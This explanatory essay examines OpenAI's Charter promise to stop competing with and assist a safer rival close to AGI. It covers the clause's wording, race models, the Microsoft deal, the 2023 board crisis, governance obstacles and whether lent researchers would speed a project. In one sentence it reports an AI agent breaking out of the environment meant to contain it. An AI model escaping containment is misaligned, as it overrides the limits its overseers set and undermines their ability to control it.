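# Could a frontier AI lab join a competitor's AGI project and speed it up?

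## What is a stop-and-assist promise, and what is it for?

A stop-and-assist promise is a commitment by one artificial intelligence (AI) developer to stop competing with a competitor that is closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), and to help it instead. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, published such a promise in 2018 in the OpenAI Charter, a one-page statement of principles. It appears to be the only published promise of its kind. Whether a company could keep such a promise, and whether the help would get the competitor to AGI sooner, depend on exactly what OpenAI promised.

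The promise concerns a small group of companies called frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. This work takes enormous computing power ("compute") and staff whom every other lab would like to hire. OpenAI, Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind (maker of Gemini) head most lists, followed by Meta and Elon Musk's xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek and several others in China. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades these companies on safety and gave them poor marks in mid-2026. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

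### The wording of the clause

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it says it will consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps somebody else achieve this. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, once said that the "true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI", a remark quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*.

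The promise follows from that mission. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore commits "to stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

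Almost every important word in the clause is undefined. "Value-aligned" could mean that the rival accepts the Charter's own principles, or only that its leaders mean well. OpenAI did not say who would judge this or estimate the odds. The Charter suggests a trigger for "close", a better-than-even chance of AGI within two years, but only as an illustration ("might be"), and it fits badly with the way labs compete. Leading labs are only months apart, so if a rival meets that condition, a lab three months behind it very probably does too. Whether the clause applies then depends on the words "before we do". If they mean that the rival must come close while OpenAI is still far off, two labs that get close at the same time would never trigger the clause. If they mean only that the rival will probably finish first, a lead of a few weeks would be enough.

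"Assisting" is the vaguest term of all. A lab can stop competing on its own, but it can't assist a rival that refuses the help. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a legal analysis that calls the promise the "Assist Clause", infers from this that the rival would have to consent in some form.

### Where the promise stands

OpenAI's website still carried the clause in August 2026. The clause also has some legal backing, though not much. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and wanted to avoid objections from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the PBC to publish the Charter, which, according to the memorandum, describes "the principles the PBC will use to execute the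 Mission".

The key verb is "publish", though one can argue that the rest of the sentence also holds the corporation to the principles it publishes. Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that campaigned against the original restructuring plan, takes roughly that view in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It regards OpenAI as having recommitted itself to stop and assist, and it quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the group concedes that the promise would have to be in the corporation's certificate of incorporation to bind it legally, and OpenAI has not put it there. The California memorandum also requires OpenAI's nonprofit parent to give 21 days' notice of certain changes, such as a change of control or of the mission, but rewriting the Charter is not among them.

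OpenAI has not withdrawn the promise, but its newer statements of principle do not renew it. In April 2026 its chief executive published five new principles, and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, did not include the promise. The nearest passage says there will be periods when OpenAI needs to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which describes cooperation between labs that all continue their own work. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that the company had become less concerned with AGI than it was almost a decade earlier. A June policy agenda from OpenAI (2026) says the five principles guide its work and also omits the promise. In September Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on its mission to confirm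 that the commitment holds and describe how it has prepared to carry it out.

The other labs have also written about competitors, mostly from the position of the lab that is ahead. The appendix on competitors in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, whose current version took effect in July 2026, covers the case in which Anthropic is ahead. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. On paper, this would fit rather well with OpenAI's clause, under which OpenAI would help a lab that is ahead of it extend its lead, giving that lab more time for caution.

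Outside such promises, labs more often treat a rival's conduct as a reason to relax their precautions. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of company safety policies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate they weigh the risk of their own models against the risk competitors' models already pose. A lab could therefore lower its safeguards because a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones.

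### Stopping, and the forms help could take

The clause combines two acts, stopping and assisting, and a lab could easily do one without the other. To stop competing, a lab would at least have to stop training frontier models. It might keep selling its existing models, and so still compete for customers but not for AGI, or it might leave the market altogether. Either way, the leader would face less competition but get no other help.

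Help could take at least seven forms, and a real agreement would probably mix them.

| Form of help | What the leader receives | What remains of the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Researchers and engineers, on loan or permanently | A company with products but few people to build new models |
| Compute | Time on the helper's chips | A lab with its staff intact and little to train on |
| Money | Cash, as a gift, loan or investment | A separate firm, perhaps with a stake in the leader |
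| Know-how | Unpublished methods, data, records of failed experiments, possibly the models themselves | Everything except its secrets |
| Safety work only | Testing, monitoring and research aimed at making the leader's models safe | A separate firm that no longer builds frontier models |
| Joint venture | A new company, owned by both, that runs the AGI project | A parent company with its other business |
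| Full merger | The whole organisation | Nothing separate |

The list runs very roughly from help a lab could withdraw within a month to help it could never take back. Competition law also treats these forms differently. The Charter's text favours none of them, so a lab could claim to have kept the promise either by sending twenty safety researchers to the leader or by dissolving itself into the leader.

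### Why a lab might promise to lose

A stop-and-assist promise is meant to remove race pressure. A lab that spends an extra half-year testing a model may lose customers, staff and investors to a lab that doesn't, and it may lose much more if they are competing to build AGI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI suspended training runs and tests of its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said the suspension came at "a real competitive cost". Early in 2026, Anthropic gave up its pledge to halt training if safety work fell behind. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive argued that unilateral commitments make little sense while competitors are "blazing ahead".

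*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, formalized this reasoning before OpenAI existed. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

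Suppose the teams can see one another's capability and the leader is ahead by a margin Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up must cut its own to just under *s* − Δ to overtake, and its payoff from winning is then about *s* − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking when *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. To avoid being overtaken, the leader can raise its safety only to Δ/*e*, which is proportional to its lead, or to the maximum of 1 if Δ exceeds *e*.

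Suppose full precautions would take a year, the leading lab is three months ahead of the second and nine months ahead of the third, and every lab cares only about winning (*e* = 1). The leader can spend its three-month lead on precautions, which gives a safety level of 3/12, or a one-in-four chance of avoiding disaster. If the second lab drops out, the nearest rival is nine months behind and the leader can reach 9/12, even before any lab assists another. If the third lab drops out instead, the level stays at 3/12, because only the nearest rival limits how much time the leader can spend on safety. These numbers come from a simple linear model and are not forecasts, but the ordering they give is the reason for the "stop" half of the promise.

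The "assist" half acts on the other variable. A lab that would be content to see a safe rival win has an *e* near zero, and in the model such a lab never cuts corners to overtake, however careful the leader is. If the leader believed the promise, it would therefore ease the pressure to cut corners years before anyone invoked it. A joint venture that gave the helper a share in the result would be more convincing than a statement on a website. But Armstrong and his co-authors also concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. The clause depends on labs knowing who is close to AGI, so they would have that knowledge while they were still racing.

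A year after the Charter, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then connected with OpenAI, restated the problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They treated safety as a collective action problem, in which each company would prefer that all be careful but fears being careful alone. They argued that cooperation is more likely when companies trust each other, share in the gains, lose little if a partner defects, gain little by defecting themselves, and all stand to suffer if cooperation fails. By these criteria the Charter's promise is hard to keep, because a lab that has stopped training and lent out its staff would lose a great deal if its partner defected.

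Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He also thinks it is bad to get responsible developers to slow down by themselves when others won't. Part of that objection applies to a stop-and-assist promise, because it removes one careful lab from the field, though it leaves another careful lab further ahead.

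### Time for caution and added speed

Judging the promise involves two separate questions, how much time it gives the leader for caution and how much faster it makes the leader's project. The same example shows how the answers relate. Suppose the leader is twelve months from AGI at full speed, the helper is fifteen months away, and the third lab is twenty-one.

| Case | Leader could finish in | Nearest active rival finishes in | Months to spare |
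|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops | 12 months | 15 months | 3 |
| Helper stops and gives no help | 12 months | 21 months | 9 |
| Helper stops; its help saves two months | 10 months | 21 months | 11 |
| Helper stops; its help costs two months | 14 months | 21 months | 7 |
| Helper stops; its help costs six months | 18 months | 21 months | 3 |

Help can slow a project, because newcomers need teaching and merged organisations need sorting out. Later sections discuss how often this happens. The table shows that the promise could still serve its main purpose even if the help failed to speed up the leader. In this example, the help would have to delay the leader by six months to leave it with as little slack as in the original race. But if help does slow the leader, stopping without helping is better.

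Where help really does add speed, the two aims are compatible only if the leader uses the saved months for caution. Suppose the help saves four months. A leader that uses them for testing has thirteen months available. A leader that launches in month eight has brought AGI forward by four months, which leaves everyone outside the project, from legislators to safety researchers at other institutions, less time to prepare. By then the helper may have little say, having already handed over its people or its chips. A leader's own commitment, like the one in Anthropic's policy, would therefore matter a great deal to anyone considering keeping the Charter's promise. Safety-only help avoids most of the conflict, because it helps the leader use its time better without bringing AGI much closer.

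### When the third lab is close

All of this assumed a third lab nine months behind the leader. When the helper stops, the leader gains time equal to the gap between the helper and the next lab still racing. If the third lab is seven months behind the leader, the helper's exit adds four months. If it is four months behind, the exit adds one, and if the help then delayed the leader by two months, the leader would have two months to spare, less than the three it would have had if nobody had stopped. If the third lab is level with the helper, stopping adds nothing.

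A close race is the realistic case. Three labs are at the front, and the best Chinese models, which anyone can download, trail the leading American ones by months. The exact distance is uncertain because comparisons use released models, while labs keep stronger ones in-house, and because being three months behind on a benchmark need not mean being three months further from AGI. If one of the three labs stopped, the gap between the other two could even narrow, since the stopped lab's researchers and customers could go to the third lab instead of the leader.

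One answer is for several labs to make the promise, so that each stands down in turn. But the clause covers only a "safety-conscious" leader, and it binds only the labs that adopt it. Labs under another country's government have given no sign of wanting to. More recently, in November 2026, OpenAI proposed that all labs agree on limits to how capable their systems become relative to people, with proof of safeguards at each step, so that cautious labs are not left behind. Constantin points out that the company did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

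### Two objections to the aim

Even a promise that worked as intended might be a bad idea, because it could concentrate power. Two labs three months apart keep some check on each other, since whatever one can do, the other can soon do too. A promise that ends in a merger removes that check when it matters most. OpenAI's own Charter commits the company to avoid enabling uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the November proposal, Altman and Brockman write that commercial competition helps to prevent such concentration.

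Defenders of the clause can reply that a race also ends with a winner, and that a winner who cut corners is worse than one who did not. They can add that the helper may bargain for board seats, inspection rights or a wide distribution of the benefits before it hands anything over. The second reply seems stronger to me, but it holds only while the helper still has something to withhold, so it favours helping in stages over a full merger.

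The other worry is that the helper may back the wrong project. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that how dangerous AI proves to be depends largely on its builders and the societies that regulate them. If he is right, choosing the wrong builder is about the worst mistake the helper could make. It is also an easy one to make. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that companies may lack the information to verify a rival's safeguards, and Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough to tell which of its competitor scenarios applies. The institute's grades don't help much either, since the highest is a C+.

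Here too, the reply is to proceed in stages. A lab could make access a condition of its help, inspect the leader's work from inside, and resume its own if it disliked what it found. That works for a few months, but after a year without training runs, and with its best people gone, the lab could no longer compete. A lab could also wrongly refuse to help, and this is probably the more common error, since a company with investors will find it convenient to decide that no rival is safety-conscious enough. Karnofsky also warns that promises made far in advance can bind a company to actions that turn out not to be good for safety. OpenAI's vague wording protects it from that danger, but for the same reason gives a rival very little to rely on.

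## Why has OpenAI's promise never been carried out?

In more than eight years, OpenAI has never publicly proposed to invoke the clause. The promise has come up three times: when Microsoft invested in the company in 2019, when the board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, and when critics argued in 2026 that it was time to honour it. No rival clearly met the Charter's conditions on any of these occasions, so OpenAI has never had to decide whether to keep the promise, though the episodes do show who would obstruct it if it tried.

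### The Microsoft deal of 2019

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, led OpenAI's safety team in 2019 and had argued for the clause while drafting the Charter. Most of what is known about the clause's first test comes from his private notes, which reporters from The New Yorker obtained. Tech Brew summarised their findings in 2026, and the blogger thezvi quoted them at length in *OpenAI #16*.

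In the spring of 2019 OpenAI was negotiating a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft. Amodei gave Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a ranked list of safety demands with keeping the clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Amodei says Altman denied that the provision existed, so he read it aloud to him and then had a colleague confirm it. Altman says he doesn't remember this, but that doesn't amount to denying that Microsoft had the veto.

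The notes come from a man who now runs OpenAI's closest rival, and the contract is not public. There is also no sign that Microsoft was aiming at the Charter. Large investors often ask for a say over mergers, because a merger can change what they own. A merger veto would still have left OpenAI free to help in most ways, such as by stopping its own model training, lending researchers to the leader or sharing its methods. But OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's consent to merge into the other project, which would have been the most complete way to keep the promise.

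Whether the veto still exists is unclear. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the terms that OpenAI and Microsoft announced between 2019 and April 2026, and none of those it quotes mentions a power to block mergers. But the companies publish only summaries of their contracts, so Microsoft may have given up the veto or may never have made it public.

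The announced terms between OpenAI and Microsoft have changed in a way that makes the promise easier to keep. Until April 2026 Microsoft held exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, which would have made it hard for OpenAI to hand its models to a rival. Microsoft's licence now runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI could probably license the same models to a leader, though Microsoft could use them too.

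### The merger talks of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023, and discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend. The most detailed sworn account comes from Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder and chief scientist who sat on the board and had voted for the dismissal. He testified in October 2025 in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, another co-founder. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he describes a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI "and take over its leadership". Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy, told the board about the proposal on a call. The directors then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela.

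Sutskever recalled that Anthropic's side was excited but raised practical difficulties. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. He said the talks went on "extremely briefly". In May 2026 he testified in court that the talks had taken place and, according to Reuters, said he had been "not excited" about merging OpenAI with another company.

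The participants disagree about who started the merger talks. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. Toner publicly called this part of his testimony false. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* quotes her as saying that she had not made the call happen and that, contrary to his recollection, the other directors did not support a merger. Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, published during the crisis, reported that the board approached Amodei, partly to persuade him to replace Altman. The board is more likely to have approached Anthropic than the reverse, since it needed a new chief executive, but that does not settle which director made the call.

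Toner's testimony, which the jury saw on video, is compatible with her denial, because a director can think an option worth considering without supporting it. According to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, she described a late-night call, held while the whole executive team was threatening to resign, about a merger under which Amodei would have led OpenAI. AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"* quotes her as calling his appointment "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

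Nobody has established what the practical obstacles were. Sutskever said under oath that he didn't know. Marketing AI Institute supposes that they were the companies' agreements with their investors. This is a reasonable guess, because Anthropic had taken money that autumn from Amazon and Google, which both compete with Microsoft.

OpenAI's staff would have been an obstacle in any case. The Decoder reported that hundreds of them threatened to quit, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, his deputy Greg Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow. By the next Tuesday Altman was back and three directors, including Toner, had lost their seats. Sutskever had changed sides by then. According to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), he testified that he signed the letter demanding Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company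 from being destroyed.

Some staff signed the letter because they were worried about safety. According to Sarkariforms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. If others reasoned as she did, a merger with a careful rival might have sent much of OpenAI's staff to a company they trusted less.

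The directors were looking for someone to run OpenAI, and one of the candidates came from a competitor. They were not applying the clause, and they had dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to a rival's progress. Toner listed his lack of honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed as interim chief executive, said that the dismissal was not about safety. No one suggested that Anthropic was about to build AGI. OpenAI had the stronger models at the time, so if the clause had applied to the two companies at all, Anthropic would have been the helper.

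That week, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. The Charter rests on the same idea, since OpenAI can hardly dissolve itself into a competitor unless the mission can outlive the company. Many people nevertheless took Toner's reply as proof that the board had lost its mind. Sutskever said under oath that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would be consistent with its mission, but that his answer for November 2023 was "definitely" no.

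### Was the trigger met in 2026?

In June 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", referring to the approach to systems far more capable than people. New Yorker reporters Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote in April 2026 that this was arguably the moment when the Charter would have OpenAI stop competing and start working with others. Thezvi quoted their argument with approval.

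The clause's wording doesn't support this argument. The clause applies when another project comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, but Altman was writing about the technology as a whole or, if anything, about OpenAI's own progress. The clause gives OpenAI no reason to stop when it believes it is about to succeed itself.

Lab leaders' forecasts have become more specific since then, but they have the same gap. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is arguably more than the Charter requires. In November his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 per cent, according to a report on Digg. Legg's figure is above the Charter's even odds and his date falls within its two years, but the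 figure is the chance that any project succeeds, rather than a particular one.

The difference matters a great deal when several labs are level. If Legg is right and "success" means getting there first, the labs' separate chances of being first add up to 65 per cent. Three equally placed labs would each have about a 22 per cent chance, far short of even odds. To pass 50 per cent, one rival would need more than three-quarters of that total (50 divided by 65 is about 77 per cent).

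If "success" instead means reaching AGI within two years, whether first or not, evenly matched labs would pass even odds at about the same time. Nearly every leading lab would then qualify, including OpenAI, whereas none would if "success" meant getting there first. OpenAI would have to estimate a gap of perhaps a few weeks between projects whose best models are secret. The trigger would be clearly met only if one lab pulled well ahead and the others knew it.

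The critics' stronger argument is that OpenAI is free to discuss terms with a rival before anyone reaches even odds, since the two-year figure is only an example. If AGI may be two years away, a company that meant to keep the promise would have some reason to start now, because negotiating the details of a merger or a loan of staff could easily take a year.

### Who would decide, and whom would they trust?

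The Charter doesn't say who decides whether the conditions for its promise have been met, and OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft show how hard that decision would be. Their contract contained a separate AGI clause, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies had to agree on what counted as AGI. Willison traces how the clause changed. The 2019 announcement relied on the Charter's general idea of AGI. By 2023, according to documents that The Information described, the test was whether OpenAI's systems could earn its early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies added an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Six months later they ended the clause by making the payments independent of technological progress.

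Under that clause, the only question was whether AGI had arrived. The stop-and-assist promise depends on how likely AGI is to arrive within two years at a different company, which is harder to judge and easier to dispute. An independent panel would still be better than leaving the question to the managers of the lab that would have to shut down its own project. But the panel couldn't make a useful judgment without access to the rival's unreleased models, which would require the rival's cooperation.

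A panel could also look at whether the rival is "safety-conscious", and labs have begun to collect evidence on this. The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* that the two labs came close to an agreement to test each other's systems. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reported that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Altman also backed an essay in which Amodei called for the industry to slow down. None of this carries out the promise, but regular testing of a competitor's models would give OpenAI a better basis for judging the competitor's safety work than the competitor's press releases do.

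"Value-aligned" is the harder term to apply, because it leads each side to judge the other's character. Amodei wrote in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". He left in 2020 and founded Anthropic with his sister and other colleagues, and Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) describes a rivalry so intense that it may have brought on the AI boom sooner. Musk, whose xAI could also take the lead, went to court to have Altman removed. Altman testified in that case that he and his co-founders had not thought AGI should be under any one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are". On that view, even a rival with the best intentions might not count as value-aligned if one person controlled it.

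Sutskever, who has worked with most of these people, was gloomier in his deposition. He thought whoever ended up in charge of AGI would very probably be good at gaining power, and that choosing among them would be "a lot like choosing between different politicians". If he is right, no rival will ever meet a standard that requires it to be admirable. A more workable standard would depend on what the leading lab has agreed to, such as outside inspections and limits on how it uses AGI, rather than on its chief executive's character.

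### What a willing management could do

If the doubts were settled and OpenAI's managers wanted to help, Delaware law, which governs OpenAI's commercial arm, would give them some room to do so. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Courts generally defer to how directors strike that balance if they are informed and have no conflict of interest. A board that lent two hundred researchers to a safer rival could probably defend the decision, even if the share price fell. Giving away the entire company would be much harder to defend, and a full merger normally also needs shareholder approval.

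Only shareholders can sue a board for striking the wrong balance, and they need a minimum stake. In a private company the minimum is 2 per cent, which was about $17 billion of stock at OpenAI's May 2026 valuation of $852 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. OpenAI has been preparing to go public, and once it does, thousands of investors could sue instead of a handful. Some could sue OpenAI for neglecting its mission, but people who buy shares to make a profit seem more likely to sue over lost profits.

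OpenAI also has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, which exists to pursue OpenAI's mission. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a November 2025 interview, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer explained what the Foundation still controls after that autumn's reorganisation. It appoints the corporation's directors and can dismiss them, though two-thirds of the other investors can dismiss them too. The mission takes precedence over profit only on questions of safety and security, where a four-member committee of the Foundation's board can halt a model's release.

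The committee's power applies more clearly to OpenAI's promise to stop competing than to its promise to assist a competitor. The committee could keep OpenAI's models off the market, and if it took a broad view of security it might try to stop their training. Sending staff, chips or money to a competitor looks more like a business decision, where profit need not come second. Someone could argue that helping a careful lab that is ahead is a safety measure, but nobody has tried that argument. 80,000 Hours' summary calls the stop-and-assist commitment "binding", a stronger claim than the one made by Not For Private Gain, the campaign group Whitmer belongs to.

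The Foundation's directors also have reason to hesitate. Nine of the 11, all but Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, also sit on the corporation's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site. The site adds that Altman holds more than $2 billion of personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped competing, the nine directors on both boards would have to shut down most of the business they direct for the sake of the charity they also direct. Courts tend to defer less to directors with conflicting interests, so a shareholder would also have an easier case against them.

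Anthropic has better means than OpenAI of keeping such a promise, but it has not made one. Its October 2026 filing to go public, as Fortune described it that month, leaves ordinary shareholders with almost no control. A trust whose members may not directly hold the company's stock elects most of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single share held by a company of theirs. If they decided to merge Anthropic into a rival's project, public shareholders could probably not outvote them. The founders could also block a merger that the trust's directors wanted.

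### Contracts, investors and staff

Shareholders would accept some forms of help. If a lab has fallen behind, its investors may be glad to sell it to the leader for stock, since a stake in the leader would be worth more than all of their own lab, but they would fight a donation. The Charter does not say whether OpenAI would want payment for its help, and this may matter more to the investors than anything else in the clause. Selling would be easier than donating, but a leader that pays hundreds of billions of dollars for a competitor has that much less to spend on safety and has new shareholders who expect a return.

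The companies that supply a lab's compute would be harder to satisfy. When Microsoft put in a further $10 billion in 2023, Fortune (2023) wrote that OpenAI was in essence "lending the company to Microsoft" until it had repaid the money and more. The Nation's *The Antitrust Lessons of the OpenAI Saga* argued that Microsoft had used exclusive contracts and its hold over OpenAI's infrastructure to gain control without a takeover. OpenAI now has more suppliers and has made large commitments to them. *OpenAI Report Card* lists one contract, with the chipmaker Cerebras, worth $20 billion. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's filings show about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

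A lab that stops training still has to pay these bills, but with revenue from fewer new products. The obvious solution would be to transfer the capacity to the leader, which would also be valuable help. But the lab would usually need its suppliers' consent, and a supplier may prefer to keep two customers bidding against each other.

Staff have already stopped a board, when they revolted over Altman's dismissal in November 2023. OpenAI was then about to let employees sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Thrive Capital, the investor behind the sale, put it on hold within hours of the dismissal and signalled that it would go ahead only if Altman came back. Equity stakes have since become much more valuable. Sutskever testified that his own was worth about $7 billion in May 2026. He also said that he was not worried about his equity during the crisis, and Campbell's reason for signing was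 safety, so money does not explain the whole revolt. But a plan that made most employees poorer and involved working for a company they had spent years trying to beat would start with much less support than Altman had.

A board could reduce the resistance if it settled the terms in advance, for instance by giving employees shares in the leading lab. But it couldn't make anyone move there, because researchers can resign and a third lab would gladly hire them.

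### The case against mission guardians

Fried and Reiter, two legal scholars at Harvard, doubt that anyone should have the power to keep a promise like this. Their paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), studies "self-appointed mission guardians", people whom investors did not choose but who can override investors for the sake of a mission. Critics usually complain that guardians do too little, because the company needs investors' money, partners and staff who hold shares. Fried and Reiter think guardians can also do too much and end up harming both the investors and the mission.

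Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided to end sales by the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, and in 2022 it gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently. The board had brought about the opposite of what it wanted. Fried and Reiter see OpenAI's 2023 crisis the same way. OpenAI's board nearly wiped out the investors, Altman returned stronger, and the researchers who cared most about safety eventually left, some to found competitors.

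With a stop-and-assist promise, the worry is that a board hands the company to a careful leader, half the researchers refuse to go, and a less careful lab hires them. Fried and Reiter add that guardians at one or two firms may do little good anyway, because unguarded firms will take the opportunities that guarded ones give up. This is the third-lab problem again, and probably their strongest point against the clause.

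The evidence for the rest is thin. They rely on two failures, one of which came after the arrangement had worked for two decades, and they say themselves that guardians might work well elsewhere. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. It also isn't obvious that OpenAI's board failed because investors could not remove it. Sutskever blamed inexperience and said the process was rushed. Directors with the same powers might have got a different result if they had spoken to the staff beforehand and had a successor ready.

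Fried and Reiter propose a "kill switch" like Anthropic's, which lets a large enough majority of stockholders dismiss the guardians. They concede that it also makes guardians less able to protect the public. A board that investors could dismiss halfway through a merger would be a poor partner for the leading lab. A narrower mandate might work better. Fried and Reiter trace much of the trouble to open-ended goals like benefiting society, which leave guardians answerable to nobody. If OpenAI wrote down who decides whether the trigger has been met, what counts as a qualified rival and how much help it owes, its guardians would have less to improvise, and investors would know the risk before buying shares.

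## Would adding the rival's researchers speed up the project?

If a lab kept a stop-and-assist promise by sending its researchers to the leader, the leader would gain hundreds of people who already know how to train frontier models. Software managers have argued for fifty years about whether adding people speeds up a project already under way. The answer depends mostly on how much work remains when they arrive.

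### Brooks's law

The classic argument against adding people comes from Fred Brooks, who managed the development of OS/360, IBM's mainframe operating system, in the 1960s. When the project fell behind, he added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he wrote that adding manpower to a late software project makes it later, which is now known as Brooks's law. He admitted that the law was an "outrageous oversimplification", but its reasoning is clear enough to use in calculations.

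Newcomers need time to learn a project before their work makes up for the time they take from colleagues. While they learn, they write little useful code and make mistakes that others must fix. The people best able to teach them are those who know the project best, so teaching takes time from the staff the project can least spare.

Adding researchers also makes coordination harder. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because each person can pair up with *n* − 1 others and multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice. Expanding a lab from 500 researchers to 700, an increase of 40 per cent, almost doubles the number of pairs, from 124,750 to 244,650. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) note in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* that the formula counts possible conversations, not actual ones. If researchers worked in teams of ten and only the team leaders talked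 across teams, the same expansion would raise the number of pairs from 3,475 to 5,565. That is an increase of 60 per cent, which is still faster than the growth in staff but manageable.

Some work can't be divided among more people. A training run that needs three months on the available chips takes three months whether the project has 50 researchers or 500, and a researcher who needs the result of one experiment to design the next has to wait for it.

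### A worked example

Suppose the leader has 500 researchers and 12 months of work left, or 6,000 researcher-months. The helper sends 200 people. For three months they contribute nothing and each takes up a quarter of a colleague's time, so the leader has the equivalent of 500 − 50 = 450 researchers and completes 3 × 450 = 1,350 researcher-months. That leaves 4,650. All 700 people then finish the remaining work in 4,650 ÷ 700 ≈ 6.6 months, so the project takes about 9.6 months instead of 12.

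If the larger group permanently loses 10 per cent of its output to extra meetings, duplicated work and waiting, it does the work of 630 people from the fourth month. The remaining 4,650 person-months then take 7.4 months (4,650 ÷ 630), and the project finishes after 10.4 months.

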